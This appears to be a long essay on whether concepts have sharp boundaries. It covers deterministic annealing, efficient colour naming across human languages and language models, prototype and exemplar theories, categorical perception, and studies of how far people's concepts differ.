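Deterministic annealing, a clustering method that takes its name from the slow cooling of materials, shows how the number of categories can jump while everything else changes smoothly. Rose (1998), in *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, starts with a set of data points and several movable cluster centres, and minimises

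D − T × H.

Here D is the average squared distance between a point and the centre of its cluster, H measures how random the assignment of points to clusters is, and T, the temperature, sets the weight given to H. The procedure alternates between two steps. It assigns each point x to each centre c with a probability proportional to exp(−(x − c)²/T), then moves each centre to the average of the points, weighted by those probabilities. Once the centres stop moving, it lowers T slightly and repeats both steps.

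At a very high temperature, every point belongs almost equally to every cluster, so all the centres end up at the average of all the points and there is effectively only one cluster. A high temperature corresponds to a tight limit on memory, because nearly random assignments carry very little information about the points. At zero temperature, each point belongs entirely to the nearest centre.

Suppose a mind meets sticks of every length from 0 to 12 centimetres, all equally often. The lengths have a mean of 6 and a variance of 12, and they don't cluster at all. Put two centres at the mean and nudge them apart, to 6 − ε and 6 + ε. Longer sticks now lean slightly towards the upper centre, and when the procedure recalculates the averages, the centres move to

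6 ± (2 × variance / T) × ε.

The centres fall back together if T is more than twice the variance and move further apart if it is less, so the first split comes at a temperature of 24. When the data have several dimensions, the relevant variance is the one along the direction in which the data vary most. A course notebook from LRI, a French computer science laboratory, uses this rule to locate the first split.

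The table shows how the sticks are grouped as the temperature falls. I call the upper cluster "long". The last column shows how much information a stick's category provides about its length.

| Temperature | Clusters | Centres (cm) | Chance that a 7 cm stick is "long" | Chance that a 9 cm stick is "long" | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 6.0 | – | – | 0 |
| 23 | 2 | 5.1 and 6.9 | 54% | 62% | 0.05 |
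| 12 | 2 | 3.3 and 8.7 | 71% | 93% | 0.56 |
| 8 | 2 | 3.1 and 8.9 | 81% | 99% | 0.72 |

Each cluster splits again when the temperature falls to twice the variance of the lengths within it. Rose's thesis, *Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, computes the first critical temperature exactly and later ones approximately. For the sticks, a numerical solution gives a temperature of about 7.3 for the second split.

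The number of clusters jumps from one to two, but everything else in the table changes continuously. Just below 24, the two centres are almost in the same place, and we learn almost nothing about a stick from knowing that it is "long". The mind's two categories become useful only when the centres are much farther apart.

The position of the boundary can also vary continuously, because it depends on the data. If a second mind encounters sticks of up to 13 centimetres, its first split comes at a temperature of about 28.2 instead of 24, so at 26 the two minds have different numbers of categories. At a temperature of 12, both have exactly two categories, but the boundary is at 6 centimetres for the first and 6.5 for the second, so they disagree about whether a stick of 6.2 centimetres is more likely to be short or long. The longest stick could have been any length between 12 and 13 centimetres,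 which would give a continuous series of concepts of "long". A limit on memory can therefore produce a countable number of categories even when the possible concepts form a continuum.

Now suppose the data are clumpy, with half the sticks between 2.5 and 3.5 centimetres long and the other half between 8.5 and 9.5. The first split comes at a temperature of about 18.2 and the next at about 0.17, so two categories are the right number over a hundredfold range of temperatures, compared with about a threefold range for the evenly spread sticks. Minds with very different amounts of memory would find the same two clusters, which supports Wentworth's answer to the palette objection for clumpy data.

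### Colour names in human languages

Colour is a good test because it is continuous and researchers have recorded how people name it in many languages. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages add basic colour terms in roughly the same order: first terms for dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue, and then other colours. In the later World Color Survey, native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named the same 330 coloured chips.

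*Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) used these data, and data for English, to test whether colour vocabularies are good solutions to the bottleneck problem. In its model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour. A good vocabulary gives the listener a lot of information about the colour while its words preserve little information about what the speaker has in mind. The model treats the speaker's idea of each colour as slightly blurred and represents it as a bell curve in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two similar colours roughly matches how different they look.

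The model gives a maximum accuracy for each level of complexity, and real languages come close to it. On average they fell 0.18 bits short, compared with 0.70 bits under an earlier theory that measures complexity by the number of common colour words. The best-fitting value of β, the weight on accuracy relative to complexity, averaged 1.03 across languages, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Speakers therefore behave as if a bit of accuracy mattered only slightly more than a bit of complexity, and very small differences in β account for much of the variation between languages.

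Zaslavsky and colleagues tested whether other sensible vocabularies would do as well. They made 39 artificial variants of each language by rotating its whole set of categories around the hue circle, which keeps the number and general shape of the categories but moves their edges. In 93 per cent of the languages, the real vocabulary did better than every variant, and in the remaining 7 per cent it did better than most of them. The edges of colour categories are therefore not arbitrary, although the test moves them all together and doesn't show how much worse a vocabulary would do if only one edge moved.

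The bottleneck model also predicts which chips people will disagree about. The average distance between a language and its matching ideal system was 0.18 for this model and 0.47 for the earlier theory, on a scale where 0 means identical naming and 1 means unrelated naming. If we keep only the most common word for each chip, the two theories do about equally well, at 0.31 and 0.32, so nearly all of the bottleneck model's advantage comes from predicting soft boundaries.

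The model requires an estimate of how often people talk about each colour, and this estimate came from the naming data themselves. Testing the model on languages left out of the estimate guards against some of this circularity. When all the chips were instead assumed to be talked about equally often, the average shortfall rose only to 0.24 bits, but the distance from the ideal system rose to 0.39. The estimate therefore matters little to the claim that languages are efficient, but a good deal to the claim that the model predicts their particular categories.

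### Does a language either have "blue" or lack it?

As β rises, the categories in the ideal colour system split repeatedly, as they did for the sticks, and new ones appear roughly in Berlin and Kay's order. The main exception is yellow, which comes first in the model, while languages with few colour terms mainly have categories for black, white and red. A follow-up, *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019), applies the same model to objects and animals.

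Between splits, a category can be present to different degrees. Agarabi and Dyimini, two languages in the survey, each have six major colour categories, and the model places them close together, just after the split that produces blue. Dyimini speakers use their blue category clearly, but Agarabi speakers agree much less about theirs. In Culina, which the model places just after green appears, some speakers use a green category, but it is not the most common answer for any chip, so a researcher who recorded only the most common word for each chip would miss it.

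This doesn't rule out the idea that a mind either has a concept or lacks it, because the survey data average over the speakers of a language. If half the speakers had a sharp concept of blue and the other half had none, the average would show a faint blue category even though no individual had a faint one. A language could therefore change gradually even if each speaker changed suddenly, and we can't tell from the averages whether speakers change suddenly or gradually.

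Relativists about colour go further and conclude from the variation that colour boundaries are conventions, so a language could divide the spectrum almost anywhere. Languages certainly differ in how many colour terms they have and where the boundaries fall, so the categories can't be predicted from human colour vision alone. The usual reply is that the variation follows a pattern. If boundaries were only conventions, we wouldn't expect unrelated languages to lie so close to the same curve, or rotated vocabularies to do consistently worse.

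The reply counts against the claim that categories are arbitrary, but it leaves considerable room for variation. It attributes the different numbers of categories across languages to different values of β, which can vary continuously. It also assumes that speakers of all languages need to talk about any given colour equally often. If their needs differ, each language has its own curve, and the best boundaries can shift with those needs. A shared principle can therefore produce similar but not identical categories.

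### Convex regions

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometrical test for natural concepts. *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World* (Scholz, 2025) explains it with colour. Colours form a space with three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness), and the closer two points are in this space, the more alike their colours look. Researchers can build such a space by asking people how similar pairs of colours are and arranging the colours so that the distances fit the answers. A concept such as "green" is a region of this space.

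Gärdenfors holds that a natural concept must be a convex region, meaning that every point between two points in the region is also in it. If lime and turquoise are both green, for example, the shades between them should be green too. He doesn't think convexity is enough, and his fuller account adds other requirements, such as being easy to process. Minds benefit from informative categories but have limited memory, and on his account balancing the two produces convex regions.

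If a mind stores one typical example of each colour and assigns every shade to the nearest example, the resulting regions are also convex, provided that nearness is measured by straight-line distance. Deterministic annealing at zero temperature similarly assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, so the bottleneck approach and Gärdenfors's proposal have much in common.

The boundary between two categories can still vary continuously when the categories must be convex, or when each item is assigned to the category whose typical example is nearest. Any cut-off between short and long sticks gives two convex categories. Assigning sticks by their nearest typical example puts the cut-off halfway between the typical short stick and the typical long one, so making the typical long stick one centimetre longer moves the cut-off by half a centimetre.

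Whether a category is convex also depends on the similarity space, so a category that is convex in one mind's space may be scattered across another's. Scholz notes that the framework allows different people to have different spaces, and that Gärdenfors relates naturalness to practical interests such as survival. A neural network could therefore have only convex categories by its own measure of similarity and still sort colours in ways that people find bizarre.

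### Neural networks that invent colour words

If limited communication produces colour categories, artificial networks that have to communicate should develop them too. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a game that required telling colours apart. The networks developed vocabularies that balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This result depended on the messages being discrete. Because the networks had neither human eyes nor human brains, this suggests that efficient colour categories come from having to communicate in separate words.

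*NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) shows that the choice of word also depends on the situation. Its agents first learned colour names from human data, then practised with a game in which one agent names a colour and the other picks it out. Like people, the agents used more informative words when the alternatives were similar and less informative ones when they were easy to tell apart. Training them to communicate more accurately also gave them a richer vocabulary. Whether an agent calls a shade "purple" may therefore depend as much on the alternatives as on its concept of purple.

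### Colour naming by language models

Language models learn from human text, so we might expect them to have picked up English colour categories. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) tested 39 models from six families on the 330 colour chips of the World Color Survey. They described each colour to most models as three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue on a screen, and also showed images to models that could accept them. The models had to name each colour using a fixed list of English colour words.

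Many models named colours surprisingly badly. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to naming them as English speakers do, but no model matched English speakers perfectly. Larger models generally did better, as did those with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, though a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 did poorly. Some models' categories resembled those of small languages in the survey instead of those of English. All the models, even the best, struggled when the researchers described the colours in CIELAB coordinates, which reflect better than screen values how similar colours look to people. Evidently, a model can name colours much as people do without being able to use the space in which people compare colours as well as people can.

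The format of such tests can also make a model's categories look more separate than they are. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) used one prompt that required a single basic word, with no compounds such as "blue-green", and another that allowed any simple everyday description. The first prompt makes a model give a category label even to a shade it would otherwise describe as a mixture.

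Good performance in English might only reflect memorised examples, so Imel and Zaslavsky ran a second experiment in which the models had to learn new words. They assigned made-up words to colours at random, showed a model some of these examples, and had it label all 330 chips. They then drew new examples from those labels, gave them to the model afresh, and repeated the process. Over many generations, the labels should reveal any preference the learner has for certain kinds of categories, because arrangements that are hard to learn get lost. In an earlier experiment with people, random colour systems passed down in this way came to resemble those of real languages over thirteen generations.

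The four large models tested did something similar. Their systems became more efficient and more like human languages, and came close to the theoretical limit after roughly four generations. Each chain started with 2 to 14 words. Only Gemini 2.0 produced systems across the whole range of complexity found in human languages, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up with simpler ones. This may be because the task requires learning from many examples in the prompt (84 in the 14-word condition). Rotating Gemini's final categories around the hue circle made them significantly less efficient, but the results for the other three models were less clear.

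Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that these models have a general tendency towards efficient categories and do more than imitate their training data. The experiment supports this, since the words were new and the prompts described the colours only as items with "features". But the numbers given for those features were ordinary screen colour values, which are common online, so a model could have identified them as colours anyway. The tendency might partly reflect what the models had learned about colour names in training.

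A smaller experiment avoids some of this problem. Gemini labeled images of 64 circles, with four labels available. The circles varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, with eight evenly spaced values of each. Over the generations, Gemini's categories went from random patches to compact regions that depended on both size and angle. The circles form an even grid, so the categories cannot have come from gaps in the data. But the grid can be cut into four compact regions in many ways, so a preference for compactness doesn't determine which division a person and a model would both choose.

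## Do human categories have sharp boundaries?

Colour categories shade into one another, but until the 1970s most theorists thought that concepts in general had sharp boundaries, because they took a concept to be a definition. Evans and Green (2006) trace this classical view back to the ancient Greeks. On this view, a grandmother is a woman who is a parent of a parent. Everyone either meets both conditions or doesn't, so there are no borderline cases. As Rosch and Mervis (1975) note in *Family Resemblances*, the view also implies that all members of a category belong to it fully and equally.

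Categories such as "grandmother" and "prime number" are easy to define, but Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that everyday categories such as "game" have no definition. Games resemble one another as family members do, without all sharing any one feature. For example, chess has no ball and solitaire has no opponent. A defender of the classical view could reply that people follow a definition they cannot state, as they do with rules of grammar. To answer this, psychologists had to study how people sort things as well as how they define them.

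### Good and bad examples

In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Eleanor Rosch (1975) had people rate how good an example each item was of its category, a quality psychologists call typicality. The ten categories included birds, fruit, furniture and weapons. People found the question sensible and gave reliable answers. They rated robins as better examples of birds than penguins, for instance. Such ratings also predict response times. People confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than the same sentence about a less typical bird.

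Rosch and Mervis ran six experiments to find out why some members of a category seem more typical than others. They had people list the attributes of items and found that the most typical members of a category shared the most attributes with other members. Their 20 vehicles range from the most typical, such as the car and the truck, to the least typical, such as the wheelbarrow and the elevator.

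The classical view gives no reason to expect some members of a category to seem more typical than others, but typicality ratings cannot show that a category has a soft boundary. A grandmother with white hair and a rocking chair is more typical than one who races motorcycles, but both are fully grandmothers. People even rate triangles with three equal sides as more typical than triangles with three different sides, according to the article on categorization in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Researchers have to ask people directly about membership to find out whether a boundary is soft.

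### Cups, bookends and sinks

In the 1970s the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of containers, some of them hard to classify, and asked for their names. The wider a container was relative to its depth, the more often people called it a bowl instead of a cup. They were also more likely to say "bowl" if the container had food in it.

Labov's resulting definition of "cup", reproduced in a handout for the Université Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Sémantique distributionnelle* course, includes the probability that people will use the word. They always say "cup" up to a certain ratio of width to depth and never beyond a second, larger ratio. In between, the probability falls in a straight line. If the limits were 1.2 and 2, for example, people would say "cup" half the time for a container 1.6 times as wide as it is deep. A handle, a saucer or use for hot drinks raises the first limit.

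McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested a wider range of concepts. They gave 30 students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first belonged to the category named by the second. The students answered again a few weeks later, and 24 others rated how typical each item was of its category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often contradicted their earlier answers. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports that people changed their minds about borderline items up to 22 per cent of the time.

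The changes of mind are harder for the classical view to explain than the disagreements. If each student had their own exact definition of "furniture", students would disagree with one another, but each would give the same answer in both sessions. Ignorance does not explain the changes well either, since the students presumably knew what bookends are.

*Nature of Categories* also describes a study in which James Hampton found the same pattern. People barely accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and seaweed as a vegetable, and barely rejected sponges and tomatoes. The judgments formed a continuum from clear members to clear non-members, with no obvious break.

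*Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (Hampton, 1998) reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's results for 482 items in 17 categories. For 324 of the items, about two thirds, between 5 and 95 per cent of the answers were "yes". The lists contained many doubtful items, so this does not mean that two thirds of the things people meet are borderline cases. Typicality accounted for about 86 per cent of the variance in the share of "yes" answers, and the relationship follows an S-shaped curve. Hampton's equation, which adjusts the ratings for differences between categories, predicts 26 per cent "yes" answers for an item with a typicality of 4 out of 10, 48 per cent at 5, 70 per cent at 6 and 95 per cent at 8.

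### Why a penguin is fully a bird

The curve flattens at the top, so two items can differ a lot in typicality but hardly at all in membership. An item with a typicality of 10 gets 99.7 per cent "yes" answers, less than five percentage points more than an item with a typicality of 8. Robins are more typical birds than penguins, but both are indisputably birds.

The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith took examples like this to show that typicality and membership come from different mental processes. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, agrees that they are different quantities but thinks both can depend on how similar a thing is to the concept. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while degree of membership rises from 0 to 1 and then stops. He compares this to notes on a piano. The two highest notes are both clearly high, though one is higher, and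 we use pitch alone to judge both whether a note is high and how typical it is of high notes.

A single scale of similarity does not explain every answer. In Hampton's 1998 analysis, 36 items fell well away from the curve. People seldom accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish, yet rated them as more typical of fish than that would suggest. They accepted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often than the typicality ratings predicted. Hampton suggests that people rely more on appearance when they judge typicality and more on what a thing really is when they judge membership.

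### Prototypes and exemplars

One explanation for soft category boundaries is that the mind represents each category by a prototype, a summary of what its members tend to be like. In Hampton's version, the prototype for "bird" is a list of weighted attributes, such as feathers, wings and flight. A person judges how well something matches the list and calls it a bird if the match exceeds a threshold.

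The threshold can vary from one occasion to another, which produces a smooth curve even though each decision is a plain yes or no. In an example from the *Vagueness* article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the threshold for calling a man tall averages 180 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5. A man of 180 centimetres then counts as tall half the time, and a man of 185 centimetres about 84 per cent of the time.

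Michael Posner and Steven Keele obtained some of the best-known evidence for prototypes in 1968. They started with a few dot patterns, such as a triangle, and moved the dots at random to make distorted versions. People learned to sort the distorted versions into categories without seeing the originals. They later classified the originals better than new distortions, and almost as well as the distortions they had practised on, as if they had worked out an average.

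Exemplar theories explain such results without a stored average. They hold that people remember individual examples and compare new things with them. An original pattern is easy to classify because it resembles many of its distorted versions. These theories also explain why people tend to classify examples they have already seen more accurately than the prototype.

Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model turns this into a formula. In its basic form, the probability of putting a thing x in category A, when the alternative is B, is

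P(A | x) = S_A(x) / (S_A(x) + S_B(x)).

S_A(x) is the total similarity of x to all the remembered members of A, and S_B(x) is the same for B. The similarity between x and a remembered example y is exp(−c × d(x, y)), where the constant c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The distance d(x, y) is the sum of the differences between x and y on every dimension, such as width or colour, each multiplied by the attention the person gives to that dimension.

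Suppose someone remembers two cups with width-to-depth ratios of 1.0 and 1.2, and two bowls with ratios of 2.0 and 2.4. If only this ratio matters and c is 3, a new container with a ratio of 1.5 has a similarity of exp(−1.5) + exp(−0.9) = 0.630 to the cups and exp(−1.5) + exp(−2.7) = 0.290 to the bowls. The chance that the person calls it a cup is therefore 0.630 / (0.630 + 0.290), or 68 per cent. The table gives the results for other containers.

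| Width divided by depth | Similarity to cups | Similarity to bowls | Chance of "cup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.549 | 0.065 | 96% |
| 1.5 | 0.630 | 0.290 | 68% |
| 1.6 | 0.467 | 0.392 | 54% |
| 1.7 | 0.346 | 0.529 | 40% |
| 2.0 | 0.141 | 1.301 | 10% |

None of the remembered cups and bowls has a ratio between 1.2 and 2.0, but the boundary between the two categories is still soft. Its position also depends on experience. A second person who remembers the same four containers and another bowl, with a ratio of 1.8, has a 33 per cent chance of calling the 1.6 container a cup, compared with 54 per cent for the first person. The concept of a "cup" can therefore vary continuously with experience, like that of a "long" stick.

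### Bundles of properties and the basic level

Rosch thought categories could have soft boundaries without being arbitrary. *Principles of Categorization* (Rosch, 1978) proposes two principles. The first is that a system of categories should provide as much information as possible for the least mental effort, which is similar to the bottleneck trade-off. The second is that the world's properties come in correlated bundles, much like the clusters in Boyd's account of natural kinds. For example, animals with feathers usually have wings and can usually fly, but few have gills.

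Rosch and her colleagues found that one level of categorization is especially easy to use. People usually call a dog a "dog", even though "animal" and "Schnauzer" are equally correct. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, describe how people can list many more attributes for a category at this basic level than for a more general one. "Animal" conveys relatively little, while "Schnauzer" takes more effort to apply.

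Properties that reliably occur together are good evidence that a category's instances cluster, and they can make the category look as if it had a definition. Hampton's data on birds show a clear break between birds and non-birds, but the break appears in the typicality ratings as well as in the yes-or-no answers. People may agree about birds because they were asked about almost no borderline cases. Hampton points out that when properties go together this reliably, defining birds as feathered bipeds will work even if people sort by similarity. His fish data have no such break. Among items with typicality ratings between 5 and 6, the share of "yes" answers ranged from 20 to 90 per cent.

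The basic level also depends on what a person knows. Typical Americans know less about plants and birds than about mammals, and they use "tree" and "bird" as basic categories alongside the much narrower "dog". Bird experts can identify a bird's species as easily as they can tell that it is a bird. This fits Wentworth's view that minds can use different concepts from the same set, at least if the finer categories follow bundles too.

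### Belief in hidden natures

People often seem to think that members of a kind share a hidden nature that makes them what they are, a belief called psychological essentialism. If people sorted things by hidden nature, an animal could definitely belong to one category even if it looked very strange.

Lance Rips tested this with a story about a bird-like creature that came to look like an insect after exposure to hazardous chemicals. People judged it more similar to an insect but still more likely to be a bird. When the story made the change a normal part of growing up, they judged the young creature more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. In both cases, their judgments of similarity differed from their judgments of membership, as essentialism predicts. Hampton objects that people had to give the creature a single classification, so they couldn't say that the accident had turned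 a bird into an insect. They also disagreed considerably about what the creature was.

Hampton's own examples gave a different result. He told people about an animal whose parents were zebras but which looked and behaved like a horse because of a special diet. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra, and only a third thought that a fruit from an orange tree was really an orange if it looked and tasted like a lemon. Some may have believed that a diet can change an animal's species, but most did not treat parentage as decisive.

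People defer to technical knowledge about animals to some extent, but this doesn't always sharpen the boundary. In his 1998 study, Hampton let people say that something was "only technically" a member of a category or "technically not" a member. Some people said that sharks, seahorses and several other items in the fish list were only technically fish, while others said they were technically not fish. Evidently, many of them thought a technical rule existed but didn't know what it required.

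Essentialism is also weak evidence that the world contains sharply separate kinds, because people hold essentialist beliefs about social groups too. They may attribute someone's nationality or social class to an unchangeable essence, even though governments can change who holds a nationality by passing a law.

### Categorical perception

Speech sounds are a more promising case for sharp boundaries. English speakers distinguish /b/ from /p/ by voice onset time, the delay between the release of air and the moment the vocal cords start vibrating. They hear "bin" if the delay is short and "pin" if it is longer. When researchers increase the delay in equal steps, listeners' answers switch sharply from one consonant to the other. In 1957 Alvin Liberman and colleagues reported that listeners also distinguish two sounds better if a category boundary lies between them. With a boundary at 20 milliseconds,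 for example, delays of 10 and 30 would be easier to tell apart than delays of 40 and 60, although both pairs differ by 20 milliseconds.

This effect, called categorical perception, suggested that the mind turns a continuous signal into discrete categories at an early stage. Newborns show it too, and some researchers concluded that people are born with detectors for speech sounds. But chinchillas, which do not speak, respond to these sounds in a similar way, so the boundary probably comes partly from hearing that mammals share. Two species may therefore share a boundary because their ears are similar, even if there is no gap between the sounds themselves. Speakers of different languages also draw boundaries in different places, which shows that learning matters.

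More recent work suggests that perception is less categorical than earlier experiments indicated. In many of those experiments, people had to choose between two labels for a speech sound, and they tend to hear the sounds in a more graded way when the task does not force that choice. Colour perception also depends on the task. People often distinguish a blue from a green better than two equally different blues, but this advantage shrinks or disappears when they answer by picking a colour from a continuous range.

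Context can also change which category a sound falls into. People hear a sound halfway between "s" and "sh" as "s" at the end of "malpractice" and as "sh" at the end of "abolish". A fixed cut-off on the sound itself could not produce both results.

In a 2022 review, Bob McMurray calls categorical perception a myth. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, hearing a colour word can briefly change how well people distinguish colours, but the evidence that learning a category permanently distorts perception is much weaker. The encyclopedia suggests that people use categories in perception when they help with the task. A permanent distortion would be a disadvantage, because someone who ignores the difference between two blues today may need to see it tomorrow.

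### Soft boundaries and separate concepts

Most of these experiments test for a sharp boundary, which many everyday concepts lack. The work on correlated properties is about whether instances cluster, which is common among birds and less so among fish or furniture. Neither result settles whether concepts are separate from one another.

People can share a concept that has a soft boundary, as with "bald". If two people's thresholds for "tall" have the same average and vary by the same amount, they have the same concept, even though they will sometimes disagree about a particular man. We could refute the claim that people's concepts are separate only by finding that their average thresholds form a continuous series. This seems likely for "tall". For "bird", small differences in threshold would rarely matter, because few animals are near the boundary.

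McCloskey and Glucksberg's second session gives some evidence on whether people share a single soft concept. In Hampton's example, 60 per cent of people say that chess is a sport. If each person had a 60 per cent chance of saying "yes" each time, two answers would differ 48 per cent of the time, whether they came from one person or two. But the students contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted one another. They may have remembered some earlier answers, but with 540 pairs and a gap of weeks, they more likely had slightly different versions of the concepts. The concepts could still be separate if, for example, people's versions of "furniture" are much closer to one another than to any other concept.

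## Do different people hold the same concepts?

McCloskey and Glucksberg's students seemed to have slightly different versions of "furniture". Wentworth denies that this happens with natural abstractions. He says two people will not have notions of snow that are arbitrarily close yet different. People rarely notice such small differences in ordinary conversation, but psychologists have looked for them by asking people what they associate with a word and which things they find similar to what it names.

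### Is a penguin more like a chicken or a whale?

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States to make similarity judgments. Half judged ten animals and half judged ten politicians. Each participant had one target, such as "penguin", and saw each of the 36 possible pairs of the other nine items twice. For each pair, they chose the item more similar to the target and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree.

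People repeated their own answer 88 per cent of the time, so they were not guessing, but they agreed with one another less. Marti and colleagues put the agreement between people at 50 per cent on average, and as low as 33 per cent for one word. These figures must come from a stricter measure than the share of matching answers, because two people choosing between two options will match about half the time even when opinion is evenly divided, and more often when it isn't.

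To count the versions of each concept, Marti and colleagues grouped participants by their answers, using a model that estimates the number of clusters from the data. The model assumes that everyone in a cluster has the same chance of giving each answer, and that members will probably disagree with each other about as often as people contradict themselves. More clusters fit the answers better, but the model penalises each extra one, so the estimate falls between a single cluster for everyone and a separate cluster for each person.

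With about 100 people per word, Marti and colleagues found 5 to 13 clusters of people for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same cluster ranged from 14 to 70 per cent for animals and from 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. They conclude that most people we meet do not share our concept, but this is not true of the animals for which the chance was close to 70 per cent.

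They also estimated how many versions exist in the whole population, with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. In its basic form, the formula adds roughly

f₁² / (2f₂)

to the number of clusters found, where f₁ is the number of clusters with one member and f₂ the number with two. If 100 people fall into ten clusters, of which four have one member and two have two, the estimate is about 14. For the real data, the estimates ran from about 5 to 50.

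A second experiment used features instead of similarity. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about whether 105 adjectives applied to two animals or two politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but not on whether they are graceful. The model found 6 to 11 clusters for animals, close to the first result. Marti and colleagues also report a cosine similarity of 0.92 between the two experiments' word-by-word cluster counts. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because two unrelated lists of counts, each with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, would also have a cosine similarity of about 0.92.

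People were mostly unaware of the differences. Participants typically guessed that about two thirds of the others agreed with an answer, whether almost nobody did or 80 per cent did. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth argued that people would keep getting confused if a word had no natural abstraction behind it. If people can differ this much without noticing, a lack of confusion is poor evidence that they share a concept. However, few conversations depend on differences like these, such as whether penguins are more like chickens or whales.

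### Separate versions or a continuous spread?

If "penguin" has a dozen versions with gaps between them, concepts may be separate but much more numerous than words. If the versions form a continuum, people have concepts that are arbitrarily close yet different. We can't determine which is true from the number of clusters, because the model would also divide a continuum into clusters.

Suppose that people decide whether a chicken or a whale is more similar to a penguin by weighing ancestry against habitat. Those who care mostly about ancestry pick the chicken, and those who care mostly about habitat pick the whale. Suppose also that the weight on habitat is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across 100 people, and that the weight at which the answer switches is different for each of the 36 pairs and also evenly spaced. A rough calculation with the formulas of Marti and colleagues gives about six clusters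 if nobody makes mistakes, and three or four if people contradict themselves 12 per cent of the time, as the real participants did. Real people probably differ in more than one way, which would produce more clusters.

Marti and colleagues point out that a separate method for plotting the participants in two dimensions put members of the same cluster near one another. This shows that people in the same cluster gave similar answers, but that would also be true if the clusters were segments of a continuum.

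A larger sample would help show whether people hold a few separate versions of a concept or vary along a continuum. In the error-free example of a continuum, the number of clusters rises from about six with 100 people to about twelve with 1,000. With a few separate versions, the count should level off. The real counts flatten as the sample approaches 100 people, but even a continuum would add only about one cluster between 50 and 100 people. Researchers could also fit a model in which people vary smoothly and test whether it predicts held-out answers better than the clusters do.

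Ke and De Deyne (2024), in *Conceptual Diversity Across Languages and Cultures*, also ask whether people's meanings vary along a continuum or form distinct concepts. They had 152 students in Melbourne, whose first language was either English or Chinese, rate how strongly other words were associated with 42 English nouns. Their clustering model found an average of only 1.83 clusters of participants per noun, and just one for 13 of the nouns. For "satire", participants in one cluster were mostly native English speakers and gave higher ratings to words like "comedy" and "funny", while those in the other were mostly native Chinese speakers and gave higher ratings to "mean", "rude" and "cruel".

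The words and tasks differed from those of Marti and colleagues, but differences between the models may also explain part of the gap between two clusters and ten. Ke and De Deyne's model estimates how much the members of a cluster vary, so one broad cluster can include people with quite different ratings. Marti and colleagues' model fixes that amount in advance. Neither number can safely be treated as the number of concepts people have.

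Ke and De Deyne also found that people with better English vocabularies gave ratings closer to the native speakers' average, with a correlation of 0.47. This could mean that learners' concepts gradually become more like those of native speakers. But the calculation included the native speakers, who presumably had both larger vocabularies and more typical ratings, so the correlation might appear even if no learner's concept changed.

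### Different beliefs about the same thing

A defender of claim 1b could reply that these studies measure beliefs rather than concepts. Someone who finds seals graceful and someone who doesn't will point to the same animals at the zoo. In a similar example from Wentworth, people who first saw under a microscope that wood is made of cells learned something about trees, but did not change their minds about which things were trees. Similarity judgments also depend on which features a person happens to compare. Two people may both know that penguins are birds and that they swim in the sea, yet disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale.

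This is a good reply for penguins, since nobody in the study had to decide whether anything was a penguin. It is less convincing for a word like "fairness". We can't point to fairness as we can to a penguin, so if two people disagree about what makes things fair, it is hard to say what concept they still share.

In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tried to separate disagreement about borderline cases from disagreement about the concept itself. They had 253 people adjust the features of cartoon faces, one slider at a time, to make them as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible. Another 684 people then rated the results for six emotions. As expected, people disagreed more about whether the ambiguous faces showed positive or negative emotions. The average distance between two people's ratings was 0.88 for these faces, 0.72 for the happy ones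 and 0.71 for the sad ones.

But when Liu and colleagues looked only at ratings of happiness, people varied more about the happy faces than about the ambiguous ones, so borderline cases don't account for all the disagreement. The participants were rating how happy a face looked, though, not whether it was happy at all. They may have disagreed about how typical a happy face was rather than about whether it belonged to the category.

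### Naming bottles and jars

Languages often divide things differently. English separates chairs, which seat one person, from sofas, which seat several, while Chinese uses *yizi* for hard seats and a different word for upholstered ones. Languages from colder places are more likely to have separate words for snow and ice. Wentworth can easily accept the snow and ice case, since he allows that some people use finer concepts than others. The words for seats are harder to explain this way, because neither language's division is a finer version of the other's.

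In 1999 Barbara Malt and colleagues compared how speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese named ordinary household containers, such as bottles and jars. The three groups divided the containers quite differently, but they largely agreed on which containers were similar. This suggests that people can see the same resemblances and still draw different boundaries, perhaps because each language has its own history of naming new products. A child learning the word "bottle" therefore has to learn where English speakers put the boundary, as well as which containers look alike.

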